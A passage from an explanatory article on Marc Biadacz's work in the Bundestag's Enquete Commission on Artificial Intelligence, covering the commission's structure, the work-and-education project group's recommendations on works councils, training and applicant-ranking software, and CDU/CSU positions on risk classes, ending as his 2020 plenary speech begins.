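# Marc Biadacz in the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

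## The commission and Biadacz's place in it

The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the German parliament, the Bundestag. Between September 2018 and October 2020, its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts studied the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on German society, the economy and working life, and drew up recommendations for the legislature. Marc Biadacz, a Christian Democrat from Böblingen in south-western Germany, worked in the project group on work, education and research, and spoke when the Bundestag debated the commission's final report. Most of what the commission published is joint work, so readers need to know how its texts were written and who was responsible for them to identify Biadacz's own views on AI.

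### How the Bundestag set up the commission

The Bundestag sets up an Enquete (inquiry) commission when it wants advice on a subject too broad for one standing committee. The commission can make recommendations but not law. Outside experts sit on it as members, whereas a committee would only invite them to a hearing. *Enquete-Kommissionen*, a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook, sets out the rules. Each parliamentary group sends one member, or several if the Bundestag so decides, and there should be no more than nine other members. The AI commission had 19 experts, so the Bundestag evidently treats the limit of nine as a guideline. A commission has to report early enough for a debate before the parliamentary term ends. If it cannot finish, it submits an interim report and the Bundestag decides whether the work continues.

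Green members of parliament raised a weakness of the format in 2020, writing that an Enquete commission has an effect only if the federal government takes up its recommendations, examines them and acts on them where it can. Their question opens the government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*.

In May 2018 the leaders of the governing coalition partners, the CDU/CSU group (the joint parliamentary group of Germany's two Christian Democratic parties) and the Social Democrats (SPD), agreed to propose a commission. Their paper, published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), set the aim of making Germany an international leader in AI and scheduled a motion for June and a vote before the summer recess. The planned title was "social responsibility and economic potential". By the time the motion reached the floor on 28 June 2018,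 the liberal FDP and the Left party had joined as sponsors, and the title had become "social responsibility and economic, social and ecological potential".

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), the stenographic record of that day, indicates what the sponsors wanted. Nadine Schön, the first speaker for the CDU/CSU group, expected members of parliament to debate the subject with scientists, theologians, business people, unions and employers. They would have to establish where Germany stood internationally, which ethical standards and principles should govern research and use, and how far AI was changing work. Martin Hebner of the far-right AfD interrupted to ask what was left to define, since companies were already using the technology and the commission would not report until 2020. Schön replied that politicians do not tell individual companies how to arrange their work,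 but set the conditions under which they use a technology's opportunities and contain its risks.

Biadacz did not speak in that debate. The speakers for the CDU/CSU group were Schön, Tankred Schipanski, Hansjörg Durz and Andreas Steier, and Durz and Steier later worked in the commission. Later the same day, the four sponsoring groups proposed a separate Enquete commission on vocational training in the digital world of work, so a second body examined much of what would become Biadacz's field.

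The commission decided at its start in 2018 not to hold all its meetings in public, which limits what anyone can know about individual members. The Greens had moved that every meeting be public, but the CDU/CSU group and the SPD voted the motion down, as Brüßler reported in the parliamentary newspaper *Das Parlament*. The Greens' speaker objected that people would not accept such a technology unless they trusted it, and that meeting in private would not help. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* (2019), the meeting of 4 November 2019 was to last two and a half hours. The public could attend for the first twenty minutes, while two speakers from the government's Data Ethics Commission presented their results, but not for the questions, discussion and votes on amendments that followed.

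### Members, meetings and project groups

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble present (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). Wille (2019), in *»Big Data«, gleich Kontrolle und Profit*, summarised its mandate as investigating the future effects of AI on society, the economy and working life, and formulating recommendations for the state. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD became its chair. According to her curriculum vitae (Kemmer, 2026), Ronja Kemmer led the CDU/CSU members from September 2018 to October 2020.

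The parliamentary groups chose the expert members. One of them was Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist at Kaiserslautern whose laboratory examines how algorithms make decisions about people. The Bundestag's lists place her with the Left party. Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018) quotes Zweig as pleased that many of the members of parliament also had experience in information technology. The choice of experts was still political, because each expert counted towards the group that chose them. The lists print experts and members of parliament together, in one row for each parliamentary group.

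The commission and its project groups held 94 meetings over two years, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled extracts from the final report for trade-union readers. Lothar Schröder was an expert member of the commission and belonged to the national executive of the service-sector union ver.di until September 2019. René Röspel led the commission's SPD members. They chose passages useful to employees and unions, so the selection is slanted towards those groups' interests, but the passages are unaltered and have page references to the original.

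The members divided the subject among six project groups, which worked three at a time in two rounds. Each of the six parliamentary groups supplied the chair of one project group (Deutscher Bundestag, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2020).

| Project group | Round | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the Economy | First | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) |
| 2. AI and the State | First | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) |
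| 3. AI and Health | First | Anna Christmann (Greens) |
| 4. AI and Work, Education, Research | Second | René Röspel (SPD) |
| 5. AI and Mobility | Second | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) |
| 6. AI and Media | Second | Joana Cotar (AfD) |

The rounds overlapped a little. On the afternoon of 4 November 2019, the commission was due to vote on amendments to the drafts on the economy, the state and health, and to hear first reports from the groups on work, mobility and media. The group on the economy dated its summary 18 December 2019. The group on work met from October 2019 to June 2020, so its last months fell in the first wave of the coronavirus pandemic. Its members found the time too short. They only began to discuss the future of the social security system and suggested that another body take it up. The commission released short versions of the texts on work, mobility and media on 25 September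 2020, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). The final report of about 800 pages followed on 28 October as Drucksache (parliamentary paper) 19/23700. It has a general part on data, liability, discrimination, ethics and other matters common to all fields, followed by a part from each project group.

### What the commission meant by AI

The general part opens with definitions that establish what every later recommendation refers to. The members defined AI systems as intelligent systems of hardware, software or both that people design to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world. Such a system takes in data, processes and analyses them, and then behaves in a way that suits the task. The report uses the term "embodied AI" for systems that act on their surroundings through a technical body, as robots do.

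Within this wide field, the commission concentrated on learning systems. People configure such a system at the outset, but it then learns from data how to solve a problem and keeps adjusting the way it works. The members noted that people often find the behaviour of AI systems hard to follow. In the rest of the report, "AI system" means a learning system, so the work chapter's recommendations about AI in companies do not automatically apply to fixed-rule programs that draw up shift plans.

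Second, the commission limited itself to "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and only to those already in use or realistic within the next few years. The extracts in Schröder and Röspel include its reasoning. No system of the day came anywhere near human abilities, and scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come. The commission considered such a development very unlikely in the short or medium term. These judgments date from 2020, two years before the public release of ChatGPT, and do not describe the AI systems of 2026.

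The limit was sensible for a body that had to advise a legislature within two years, but it meant that members tied their advice on jobs, training and workplace rules to tools with narrow uses. They did not work out what should happen if one general system could take over much of an office worker's day. If the texts Biadacz worked on contain little about this, the commission's terms of study are the first explanation to consider, before any conclusion about him.

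The section on ethics also cautions that when people speak of a machine that learns, judges or acts, they should not expect of it what they would expect of a human who does those things, and that only a human can bear responsibility.

### Biadacz and his seat

Marc Biadacz was born in Böblingen in 1979 and has represented the town and its district in the Bundestag as a directly elected member since October 2017. He studied social and political sciences in Stuttgart. According to Freelance Unlocked's *Politisches Panel zu Scheinselbstständigkeit und der Zukunft von Freelancing in Deutschland*, his jobs before parliament included project manager at a Mercedes-Benz technology company, chief of staff to the mayor of Sindelfingen, and executive vice president at Bonial International, part of the Axel Springer publishing group. In the Bundestag he has worked mainly on labour and social affairs,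 and also on digital policy. politjobs' *Office of Parliamentary member Marc Biadacz, MdB* lists him as a member of the committees for both.

It remains unclear whether Biadacz was a full or deputy member of the commission. The Bundestag's list of 12 June 2020 places him only in project group 4 and does not mark him as a deputy, but that mark applies only to project group seats. Kolbe, who chaired the commission, is marked as a deputy in group 4, and Röspel, who chaired group 4, is marked as one in group 1.

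The membership numbers also give little indication of whether Biadacz was a full member or a deputy. The list names 19 experts for 19 seats, but 39 members of parliament for the other 19. Twelve of the 39 belong to the CDU/CSU group. If the seats for members of parliament were divided in the same proportions as those for experts, the group had seven seats, and five of the twelve were deputies. Six of the twelve appear in two project groups, one in each round, as do all seven CDU/CSU experts. Biadacz is among the six who appear only once. That would fit a deputy who joined for the subject he knew, but it is weak evidence, because the smaller parliamentary groups assigned their members differently. All four FDP members of parliament on the list appear twice.

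The date he joined is just as uncertain. His party colleague Andreas Steier's *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse* dates Steier's own work in the commission from September 2018. The list shows that Biadacz belonged to the project group in June 2020, near the end of its work, and he cannot have joined the group before it began in October 2019. Whether he took part in the commission during its first year is unknown.

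### What the records can show about one member

The list of June 2020 shows little more than that Biadacz belonged to the group that wrote about works councils, retraining and AI in personnel departments, along with his CDU colleagues Jana Schimke and Andreas Steier and the experts Susanne Dehmel and Antonio Krüger. It does not show which passages he drafted, supported or merely tolerated, and because the group worked in private, there is no public transcript.

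The group's joint text has more content, but it gives a majority position. A note on the first page of the summary that the Deutscher Bundestag published in September 2020 states that the text reflects the view of most members of the project group, and that dissenting opinions would appear only with the final report. The summary does not identify who made up the majority on a given point. Even when a summary mentions a minority, it can leave its members unnamed. A footnote in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) records only that "a minority" wanted public money to go solely to AI that serves the common good. In project group 4, the CDU/CSU held five of the thirteen full seats and its coalition partner, the SPD, held three. The CDU/CSU therefore had no majority of its own, and a sentence in the joint text may well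 be a concession to the SPD. For these reasons, the recommendations can be attributed to the project group but not to Biadacz himself.

The final report contains 71 dissenting opinions, in which members depart from the majority. Signing one commits a member to its contents. But a member who signed no dissent on a passage did not necessarily agree with it, and may have let it stand for the sake of the coalition.

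Speeches and articles under Biadacz's own name come closest to his views, because he is responsible for their wording. Even a plenary speech may not fully reflect his views, since members speak in time allotted to their parliamentary group and usually keep to its line.

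## What the project group on work, education and research recommended

Project group 4, chaired by René Röspel of the SPD, covered work, education and research. Its most specific recommendations in the Bundestag's published summary concern companies and their works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees.

### The members

The group had thirteen full members and five deputies. Biadacz, Schimke and Steier sat for the CDU/CSU alongside two experts, the computer scientist Antonio Krüger and Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry association. Claudia Schmidtke was the CDU/CSU's deputy. The SPD sent Röspel, the former ver.di official Lothar Schröder and the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin. The AfD had two full members, and the FDP, the Left and the Greens had one each.

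The SPD, FDP, Left and Greens together had six of the thirteen full seats, one short of a majority. If only full members voted and all were present, a majority for the summary required at least one vote from the CDU/CSU or the AfD. CDU/CSU members therefore probably accepted most of the text, though not necessarily every sentence.

### What AI might do to jobs

The group had little evidence on how AI affected jobs, because few companies used it. In 2020, 6 percent of German companies used AI or had introduced it, and 22 percent said they were testing it or planning to. The project group on the economy cited a ministry study with a similar figure of 5 percent, in which three quarters of companies considered AI irrelevant to them. Researchers who wanted to measure the effect on employment had to use stand-ins such as industrial robots, according to extracts from the final report's chapter on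 work reprinted by Schröder and Röspel. Most of their data covered whole industries, so they could learn little about what happened to staff within individual companies.

Members started from earlier waves of automation, which had not caused large net job losses because new jobs had always more than made up for the old ones, although many people had to move into different work. But members also gave a reason to doubt that AI would follow this pattern. It could affect cognitive work, which had been relatively hard to automate, and for the first time it could affect the planning and directing of work as well as its execution. They left open whether new jobs would still outnumber lost ones in that case.

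The project group was more definitely worried about what it called a "mismatch", in which some occupations suddenly lose jobs while employers in others cannot find qualified staff. The final report's examples of workers at risk include clerks who assess creditworthiness or claims at banks and insurers, truck drivers, and call-centre workers. A mismatch can occur even if the total number of jobs stays the same, since a dismissed insurance clerk cannot simply fill a vacancy for a software developer. The members wrote that hundreds of thousands of jobs might disappear and that people would have to fill a similar number in new fields. They took some comfort from Germany's ageing population, which reduces the number of people looking for work, but thought that government, employers and unions would have to prepare for the change.

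The group had described how thin the evidence was, and it made no forecast of its own. It recommended that the state monitor the labour market sector by sector, together with industry associations, unions and research institutes, so that training courses could follow demand. It also wanted long-term studies of AI inside companies and special funding for research on employment effects, in addition to the work of the AI observatory at the labour ministry.

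### A larger role for works councils

The members expected AI to relieve people of dangerous, heavy and repetitive work. They also thought that a system that assists employees could easily become one that restricts their decisions, speeds up their work and devalues their experience. In a 2016 survey by the German Trade Union Confederation, 55 percent of respondents said that digitalisation had increased their workload. The final report contrasts this with a survey of works councils by a research institute close to the unions. The councils blamed intense work mainly on understaffing, poor management, more orders and bad organisation, and only secondarily on digital technology. The members therefore warned against attributing the trend to AI.

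The project group thought that parliament could not foresee every use of AI at work and should not try to. It wanted parliament to set the basic conditions and enable others, such as employers, works councils and unions, to work out the rules. This approach offered something to both sides of the coalition, because unions could expect more influence for works councils and employers could avoid a detailed statute on AI in the workplace.

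German law gives works councils co-determination, the right to be consulted on certain employer decisions or to approve them. It applies, for instance, when an employer introduces technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The group objected that the law assumed such equipment would stay the same for years. A learning system changes while it is in use, so a works council that examines it once may soon be dealing with a different system. The members concluded that co-determination should cover a system throughout its development, use and later changes.

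Works councils would be involved as soon as a company defines a system's aims and configures it, and would stay involved in its evaluation and operation. They would have a say in the amount and pace of work employees must do with machines. They would gain rights of co-determination and initiative on training, so they could propose measures without waiting for the employer's plan. They would also have easy access to outside experts, and the employer or the state would pay.

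The final report supports the case for earlier involvement with a 2019 survey by the union ver.di. Only 9 percent of employee representatives said their company had fully involved them in planning the use of AI, and another 23 percent said it had partly done so. Eighty-eight percent wanted more and stronger rights at the planning stage, as might be expected of employee representatives in a union survey. The group also heard from a member of an Amazon works council in Germany, whose account convinced the members that a local works council has little power over systems that a global company designs elsewhere.

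The group was content with existing occupational safety law. The ergonomics expert Sascha Stowasser told it on 13 January 2020 that the legal provisions were sufficient and that the usual risk assessment of work processes also made sense for AI. Only the technical rules under these provisions needed updating, for example for data glasses and smartwatches.

Those who worked on the chapter must have differed in their enthusiasm for stronger works councils. Its analysis of strengths and weaknesses lists co-determination both as a strength, because it can create trust among employees, and as a risk, because it can delay innovation. Both entries refer to the opposite view. A proposal for framework agreements addresses the concern about delay. The employer and works council would agree once on questions common to all AI systems, such as data protection, transparency and access to results, and then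 only on what is particular to each new application.

The chapter takes up about seventy pages of the final report, while the summary of 7 September 2020 is nine pages long. The two broadly agree, but the chapter goes further on several points.

| Subject | Summary, September 2020 | Final report, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI systems | Works councils help to define aims and configuration | The same, whether or not the system uses personal data |
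| Meetings of works councils | No recommendation | Meetings by video and legally binding electronic votes |
| Location of work | No recommendation | More influence on where companies produce goods and provide services |
| Agreements with the employer | Close cooperation, without a set form | A framework agreement, with separate agreements for each application |
| Social security | Another body should take up the subject | An expert commission in the next parliamentary term |

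The wording on personal data has the greatest practical effect. It would cover a system that sets the pace of a production line and may change the working day considerably, even if it records nothing about individual workers. The summary omits this wording, perhaps for lack of space. Employers would probably find the additions on personal data and on the location of work hardest to accept.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

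To illustrate the recommendations on personnel decisions, suppose a company with a works council wants to buy software that reads applications and ranks the applicants. The company expects 300 applications for ten posts.

Before signing a contract, management would state what the system is for, which data it will use and who is responsible for its results. The works council would join the discussion at this stage because the ranking depends on what the company tells the supplier to look for. If management asks for people who resemble its long-serving staff, it has already decided much about who will get an interview. The two sides would test the software and assess its likely consequences. Companies could also sort such systems into "criticality levels" by the harm they could do, but the members disagreed about that scheme.

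The supplier and the company using the software would both have to use high-quality data and rule out discrimination arising from the system itself. According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, unbalanced data, false assumptions and unsuitable models can put a group of applicants at a disadvantage. Good software could also make a workforce more diverse, according to the chapter. If the company had mostly hired men for technical posts and the supplier trained the software on those decisions, the software could rank women lower without being told to. The supplier would have to correct this before delivery. But the recommendation doesn't specify how to measure discrimination, so one party might check whether men and women reach the interview equally often, and another whether equally qualified men and women do. The group wanted neutral third parties to certify systems, which would help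 only once the certifiers had settled on a measure.

The group also recommended that employers should not collect or use data in personnel administration that people cannot deliberately control. It gave no examples, but employers could presumably use a curriculum vitae or a written answer, and not an analysis of involuntary facial movements in a video interview.

The employer and works council would next agree on who may see the applicants' data and rankings, and on how the company will check that the system is reliable and explainable. They could begin with a pilot. By the time it uses the software, the company would have to tell applicants that it is using it, for what purpose, and by what logic it uses each type of data. This matters all the more because the works council represents the company's existing employees, not applicants.

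A human would have to make the decision. In the example, a personnel officer might read the thirty applications at the top of the list and choose ten people. The recommendation leaves it unclear whether a human has then decided about the other 270. The group did ask for practical guidance on the rules for profiling and automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Requiring a human decision also offers little protection if the human nearly always follows the ranking. The project group on AI and the state had seen a related problem in public offices, where nobody knew how often officials would contradict a system's recommendation.

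According to figures in the final report, 53 percent of working people would accept a computer making its own decisions in spell-checking, but only 6 percent would accept this in the pre-selection of job applicants.

After the purchase, the works council would keep helping to evaluate the system. If the supplier retrained the software on new data, the company and the works council would have to review it again. The company could not blame the software for a wrongful rejection, since the members insisted that nobody should shift responsibility for damage onto an AI system or the people affected by it. Much of this procedure would not apply in a company without a works council. The group referred such companies to the law, industrial standards, and the authorities for data protection and occupational safety.

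In 2020, the General Equal Treatment Act already prohibited discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, and German data protection law required transparency and a defined purpose. The members considered the existing rules hard to apply and enforce. They asked for standards on pseudonymisation and anonymisation and supported the labour ministry's plan for an index of employee data protection. According to the final report, data protection commissioners and unions had demanded specific legislation on employee data since 1984. Schröder compared the whole final report with 21 demands of ver.di and found that they agreed only partly on this point.

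Schröder judged that the commission had met 15 of the 21 demands, partly met four and failed to meet two, which were state-supported part-time work for training and protection for whistleblowers. The score is generous, because he counted as met the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, an outcome no commission can bring about. But it indicates how comfortable a trade unionist could be with a report that the CDU/CSU also largely supported.

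### Schools, training and research

Training was the second main subject because members feared a mismatch. They wanted further training to have the same standing as initial vocational training in funding, advice and organisation. They said that employers should pay for courses that meet the employers' own needs, and that public programmes should be open to people whatever their current employment. They also wanted the system to concentrate more on older people and those with few qualifications. The members called for "massive investments" in education but did not name a sum.

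The project group recommended a national training platform to give the whole population a basic understanding of AI, including its risks. People of different ages, speakers of different languages and people with disabilities should all be able to use the platform to find courses and enrol in them. Recognised research or educational institutions would help to ensure quality.

The project group recommended adding AI and its foundations, such as mathematics and abstract thinking, to the curricula of all school types and making computer science a compulsory subject. Other subjects would also cover AI and the philosophical and social questions it raises. Trainee teachers would have to acquire digital skills in the first phase of their training. Because the federal states run Germany's schools, the Bundestag could not implement most of this itself.

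The group distinguished learning about AI from learning with it. It thought that AI systems could adapt lessons to individual pupils. But because it regarded learning as a social process, it wanted more research on how these systems affect pupils and teachers before schools relied on them. It recommended that computer scientists and engineers work with specialists in labour and education, and that public funding favour such teams. It also recommended that the state support learning software for pupils with learning difficulties and systems that replace people in dangerous places.

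The members proposed a procedure for identifying and examining critical uses of AI in public administration. They wanted offices to put any time AI saved into advice for citizens and into understaffed departments, with better quality rather than fewer staff as the main aim.

### Social security

The project group barely discussed social security. This left a considerable gap, because a system that relies on contributions from wages could lose revenue if AI shifted income from wages to the owners of machines. According to the chapter in the final report, the group made no recommendation on the substance because it lacked time and because most of the problems had little to do with AI in particular. The members wanted the proposed expert commission to include employers, unions, welfare associations, the self-employed, academics and politicians.

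The same chapter proposes an optimistic vision of working life in 2030, in which gains from AI help finance social insurance and many employees receive extra days off as an "AI dividend". Commission members disagreed about a levy on value creation, one way to collect such gains. The vision does not commit anyone to a tax.

### Biadacz's part in the group's work

Other members' part in this work is better documented. When the summary appeared on 25 September 2020, Röspel described the SPD's task in the commission as keeping employees' interests from being crushed, and named co-determination, transparency and training as the means. His statement, published by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, repeats several lines of the joint summary almost word for word. Röspel could use these lines as his party's message with little change, though this does not prove that the SPD drafted them. A month later, in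 the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), he recalled that the commission's 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. Dehmel's association, Bitkom (2020), welcomed the final report as a work of reference with lasting value.

The summary names Biadacz once, in the list at the end, as a full member. The published extracts from the chapter do not record which members attended meetings, asked questions or proposed changes.

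## The CDU/CSU's positions and the dissenting opinions

The final report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them, according to Schröder and Röspel. A dissenting opinion does not change the majority's text.

It is unverified whether Biadacz or any other CDU/CSU member signed any of the 71 dissenting opinions, including any on the chapter on work. The extracts from that chapter in Schröder and Röspel come from the joint text and carry no signatures. Party membership does not show who signed, because members of the same parliamentary group may disagree about a passage or about whether it is worth a public dissent.

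Members of the governing coalition probably needed dissenting opinions less than the opposition did. The CDU/CSU and the SPD together had a majority in the project group on work, so they could change a sentence whenever they agreed. A CDU/CSU member would mainly have had reason to dissent after losing an argument with the SPD or accepting a compromise that went too far.

Some disputes appear in the joint text itself, such as the one over a levy on value creation. The project group on AI and the state agreed that lethal autonomous weapons should be outlawed internationally but disagreed on whether negotiations should aim for a ban. The text does not identify who took which side in either case.

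### Criticality levels

The dispute over criticality levels was about how many AI systems should face special rules. In October 2019, the government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels. Systems on the first level, with little or no potential for harm, would face no special rules. Duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment would begin at the second level. Systems on the third level could also need approval before use, and those on the fourth could need continuous supervision by the authorities. The state would ban systems on the fifth level completely or in part.

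Supporters wanted duties to grow with the possible damage. Software that can deprive someone of income by wrongly rejecting a benefits claim would thus face stricter duties than a spelling checker, whose mistakes waste only a moment. The project group on AI and the state applied this reasoning to public offices. It wanted them to assign a risk class to every learning system they used and to derive the required transparency from that class. If an error could do more than trivial harm, the office would have to disclose the data the system was based on and the type and quality of its input. Officials who used the system to make decisions would need training in interpreting statistical results. The group justified these strict rules by citing the state's special powers over citizens, so its argument applies less directly to private companies.

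Opponents feared that such a scheme would put all AI under suspicion. If every system needed a classification, companies would have to show that even harmless software was safe before using it. That worry was reasonable in 2020, when few German companies used AI and small ones had little staff to spare for paperwork.

The commission's joint recommendation on risk was a compromise between the two sides. The commission wanted to avoid a "general suspicion" of AI systems and to restrict requirements to high-risk applications. The transparency required of such a system would depend on its criticality in the particular use. The commission also wanted Germany to work for a common EU strategy, which could include certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

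The compromise matters most for systems of moderate risk. For example, a learning system that a company uses to assign shifts might reach the second level of the Data Ethics Commission's scale and so be subject to some duties. Under the joint recommendation, it would face no special requirements unless it counted as high-risk, and the recommendation does not specify where high risk begins or who decides. The opponents therefore did better on the main point, although the supporters secured a link between possible harm and transparency.

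Biadacz's project group was more open to the scheme. Its members wrote that a model like the Data Ethics Commission's could also be developed for workplaces, to guide decisions about particular systems. They wanted to add a way to examine the benefits for different groups in a company, so that the rules would reflect both opportunities and risks. Their list of tasks for management includes sorting a company's AI systems into criticality levels and drawing up "usefulness profiles" for them. Critics of the original scheme could accept this version more easily because it was only guidance and took account of benefits.

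### The motion on the EU White Paper

Seven weeks before the final report appeared, the CDU/CSU and SPD groups took a joint written position on risk classes. They were responding to the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which divided uses of AI into high-risk and low-risk. The Deutscher Bundestag published their motion of 8 September 2020 as *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). Ralph Brinkhaus and Alexander Dobrindt signed it on behalf of the whole CDU/CSU group, and Rolf Mützenich on behalf of the whole SPD group. Biadacz belonged to the CDU/CSU group, but his name does not appear on the motion.

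The two groups supported European rules for AI but doubted that two risk classes were enough. They left open the option of a graded scheme but did not endorse one. They called for a review that would consider the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission and of the Enquete commission, which had not yet published its final report. They argued that any assessment had to consider both how likely a harm was and how serious it would be, and that the same application could carry different risks in different uses, even within one industry.

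Other passages are closer to the opponents' concerns. The groups wanted AI, in principle, to face no higher regulatory hurdles than other technologies. Because new rules cost start-ups and small companies money, they considered them worthwhile only where there was a real need. For low-risk uses, they preferred self-regulation based on common standards. They also wanted to add an "ecosystem of agility", with room for experiments, to the White Paper's two pillars of excellence and trust.

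In their motion, the CDU/CSU and SPD asked for clearer wording on two points that were particularly relevant to work. The European Commission had treated recruitment software and other uses that affect workers' rights as exceptional cases that were always high-risk, and the two parties wanted the exceptional cases defined more clearly. They also considered the reference to "immaterial harm" too open, although much of the harm AI can do to employees is of this kind, such as constant surveillance or an unfair rejection. They did not propose dropping either provision, so the motion is not evidence that the CDU/CSU opposed strict rules for recruitment software.

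The groups were stricter on liability. They wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable for any damage the systems caused, even if the operator was not at fault, much as keepers of cars and animals already are under German law. They also wanted to revise the rule that a product's safety is assessed as of the moment it enters the market, because updates and further learning can change an AI system afterwards. For the same reason, the project group on work argued that works councils should stay involved after a system is introduced.

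The groups were sceptical of a European agency for AI and preferred closer cooperation between existing authorities, citing the work of the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health as an example.

The motion devotes little space to employees. The groups acknowledged that many feared for their jobs, and wanted to reduce these fears through co-determination, training and measures to secure employment. They did not ask for new rights for works councils. The SPD wanted such rights, so their omission may reflect the motion's subject, European regulation, more than any CDU/CSU objection. The CDU/CSU was willing to sign the motion with the SPD, but might have written some passages differently on its own.

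### Co-determination and employee data

The joint text of the final report is much more favourable to works councils, and the SPD was not alone in shaping it. The project group on the economy, chaired by Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU, had already called for an "update" of co-determination. Biadacz's group endorsed the passage and quoted it in its own chapter. Kemmer may not have agreed with every sentence her group adopted, but the idea clearly had support outside the project group that Röspel chaired.

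According to the passage in Schröder and Röspel, the update should develop the existing balance between employees' rights and property rights. A trade unionist could read this as a promise of new rights, and an employer as an assurance that companies would keep control of their investments. The details in the work chapter support the first reading, because works councils would be involved even when a system uses no personal data.

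One argument for new rights was a gap in the Works Constitution Act, the law on works councils. Section 75 requires employers and works councils to protect employees' free development of their personality and to prevent discrimination. The project group noted that works councils had no effective right to take the initiative on this duty, which AI made more important. It saw another gap in international companies, where even European works councils had only a right to be heard and could not set rules. To address the concern about delay, the members proposed framework agreements but kept the new rights.

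The members were more cautious on employee data. Unions and data protection commissioners had wanted a specific law for decades, and the chapter contains several reasons for one. Employees depend on their employer, so their consent to the use of their data is rarely free. Courts have not ruled on every new situation, and people can reasonably disagree about which data an employer needs. A works council cannot fully solve these problems, because it can negotiate only over data processing that data protection law already permits.

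There were also arguments for keeping the existing law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied to employees, and section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act set out the purposes for which employers could use their data. The project group counted current data protection law among Germany's strengths and its inappropriate application among the risks. In the general part, the commission wanted to preserve the regulation's balance between data protection and innovation, and to clear up uncertainties partly through codes of conduct and certification.

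The members wrote that the old demands for precise legislation could gain new importance through AI, but they did not endorse them. They recommended standards, practical guidance and the spread of good examples. In its part of the report, the project group on health was more direct, writing in the context of AI in nursing care that Germany needed up-to-date data protection for employees, but it did not call for a separate law either.

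### How Schröder rated the result

Schröder compared the final report with ver.di's 21 demands and rated them green for agreement, yellow for partial agreement and red for none. His ratings, which are one member's assessment, show where the joint text went furthest towards the unions. The table includes all his yellow and red ratings and three of the fifteen green ones.

| Union demand | Schröder's rating | Related passages in the final report |
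|---|---|---|
| Early involvement of employees and their representatives | Green | Works councils help to define a system's aims |
| A binding check for dangers before AI is used | Green | Special requirements for high-risk applications |
| A ban on autonomous weapons | Green | Agreement to outlaw them, but not on seeking a ban |
| A special data protection law for employees | Yellow | Standards, guidance and good examples |
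| A legal right to lifelong training | Yellow | A right of initiative on training for works councils |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Yellow | A review of criteria for platform workers who need protection |
| A fair distribution of work | Yellow | A vision of 2030 with extra days off |
| State-supported part-time work for training | Red | More support for training, but not in this form |
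| Encouragement and protection for whistleblowers | Red | Reporting of legal violations as a task for employees |

At least two of the green ratings are too favourable. Schröder counted the ban on autonomous weapons as met, although the members disagreed about it. His rating for the binding check for dangers is also doubtful, since the joint recommendation limits special requirements to high-risk applications. He may have been thinking of the risk assessments that occupational safety law already requires.

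The table does not reliably show the CDU/CSU's own views. A green rating means that the commission adopted something close to the demand, though some members may have supported it reluctantly. A red rating does not show who opposed the demand. For instance, the CDU/CSU may have blocked state-supported part-time training, but the commission's members may equally have run out of time or preferred other kinds of support.

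### Steier's statement on the results

When the commission presented its first results, Andreas Steier, a CDU/CSU member who sat in the project group on work with Biadacz, said the two parties were focusing on a balance of opportunities and security. He said people had to remain at the centre, with AI serving them, and considered this the right approach if Germany wanted to keep up in developing new technologies. Most members of the commission could have agreed with these views, which do not settle the disputes over risk classes or works councils.

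Steier supported his optimism with a Bitkom survey published the same day, probably the one Berg and Dehmel presented in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) on 28 September. Dehmel was also one of the CDU/CSU's experts in the commission. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 percent three years earlier. Only 5 percent had never heard of it, compared with 12 percent in 2018 and 22 percent in 2017. Steier suggested that the commission had helped cause this change. The figures only weakly support this, because more than half of the fall from 22 to 5 percent happened by 2018, the year the commission began its work.

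Steier listed these results from the project group on work: computer science as a compulsory subject, digital skills for trainee teachers, investment in company training, and monitoring of the labour market. He mentioned neither works councils nor employee data, although these take up much of the chapter. He was the CDU/CSU group's rapporteur on AI research and may simply have chosen the subjects closest to his own work. In his statement for the SPD group, by contrast, Röspel had emphasised "good work" and co-determination.

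## What Biadacz said about the results, and what became of the recommendations on work

The Bundestag debated the final report on the morning of Thursday, 5 November 2020, eight days after its publication. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020) reproduces the whole debate. Fifteen members spoke in the sixty-minute slot, including four from the CDU/CSU group, and Biadacz spoke last. There was no vote, because the parliamentary groups had already voted in the commission. Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble closed the item by stating that the Bundestag had taken note of the report.

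### Biadacz's speech

Biadacz began by calling AI the key subject if Germany and Europe were to remain among the world's leading places for innovation. He described them as home to tinkerers and thinkers, and said that they faced hard international competition and that AI needed to carry a European and German signature.

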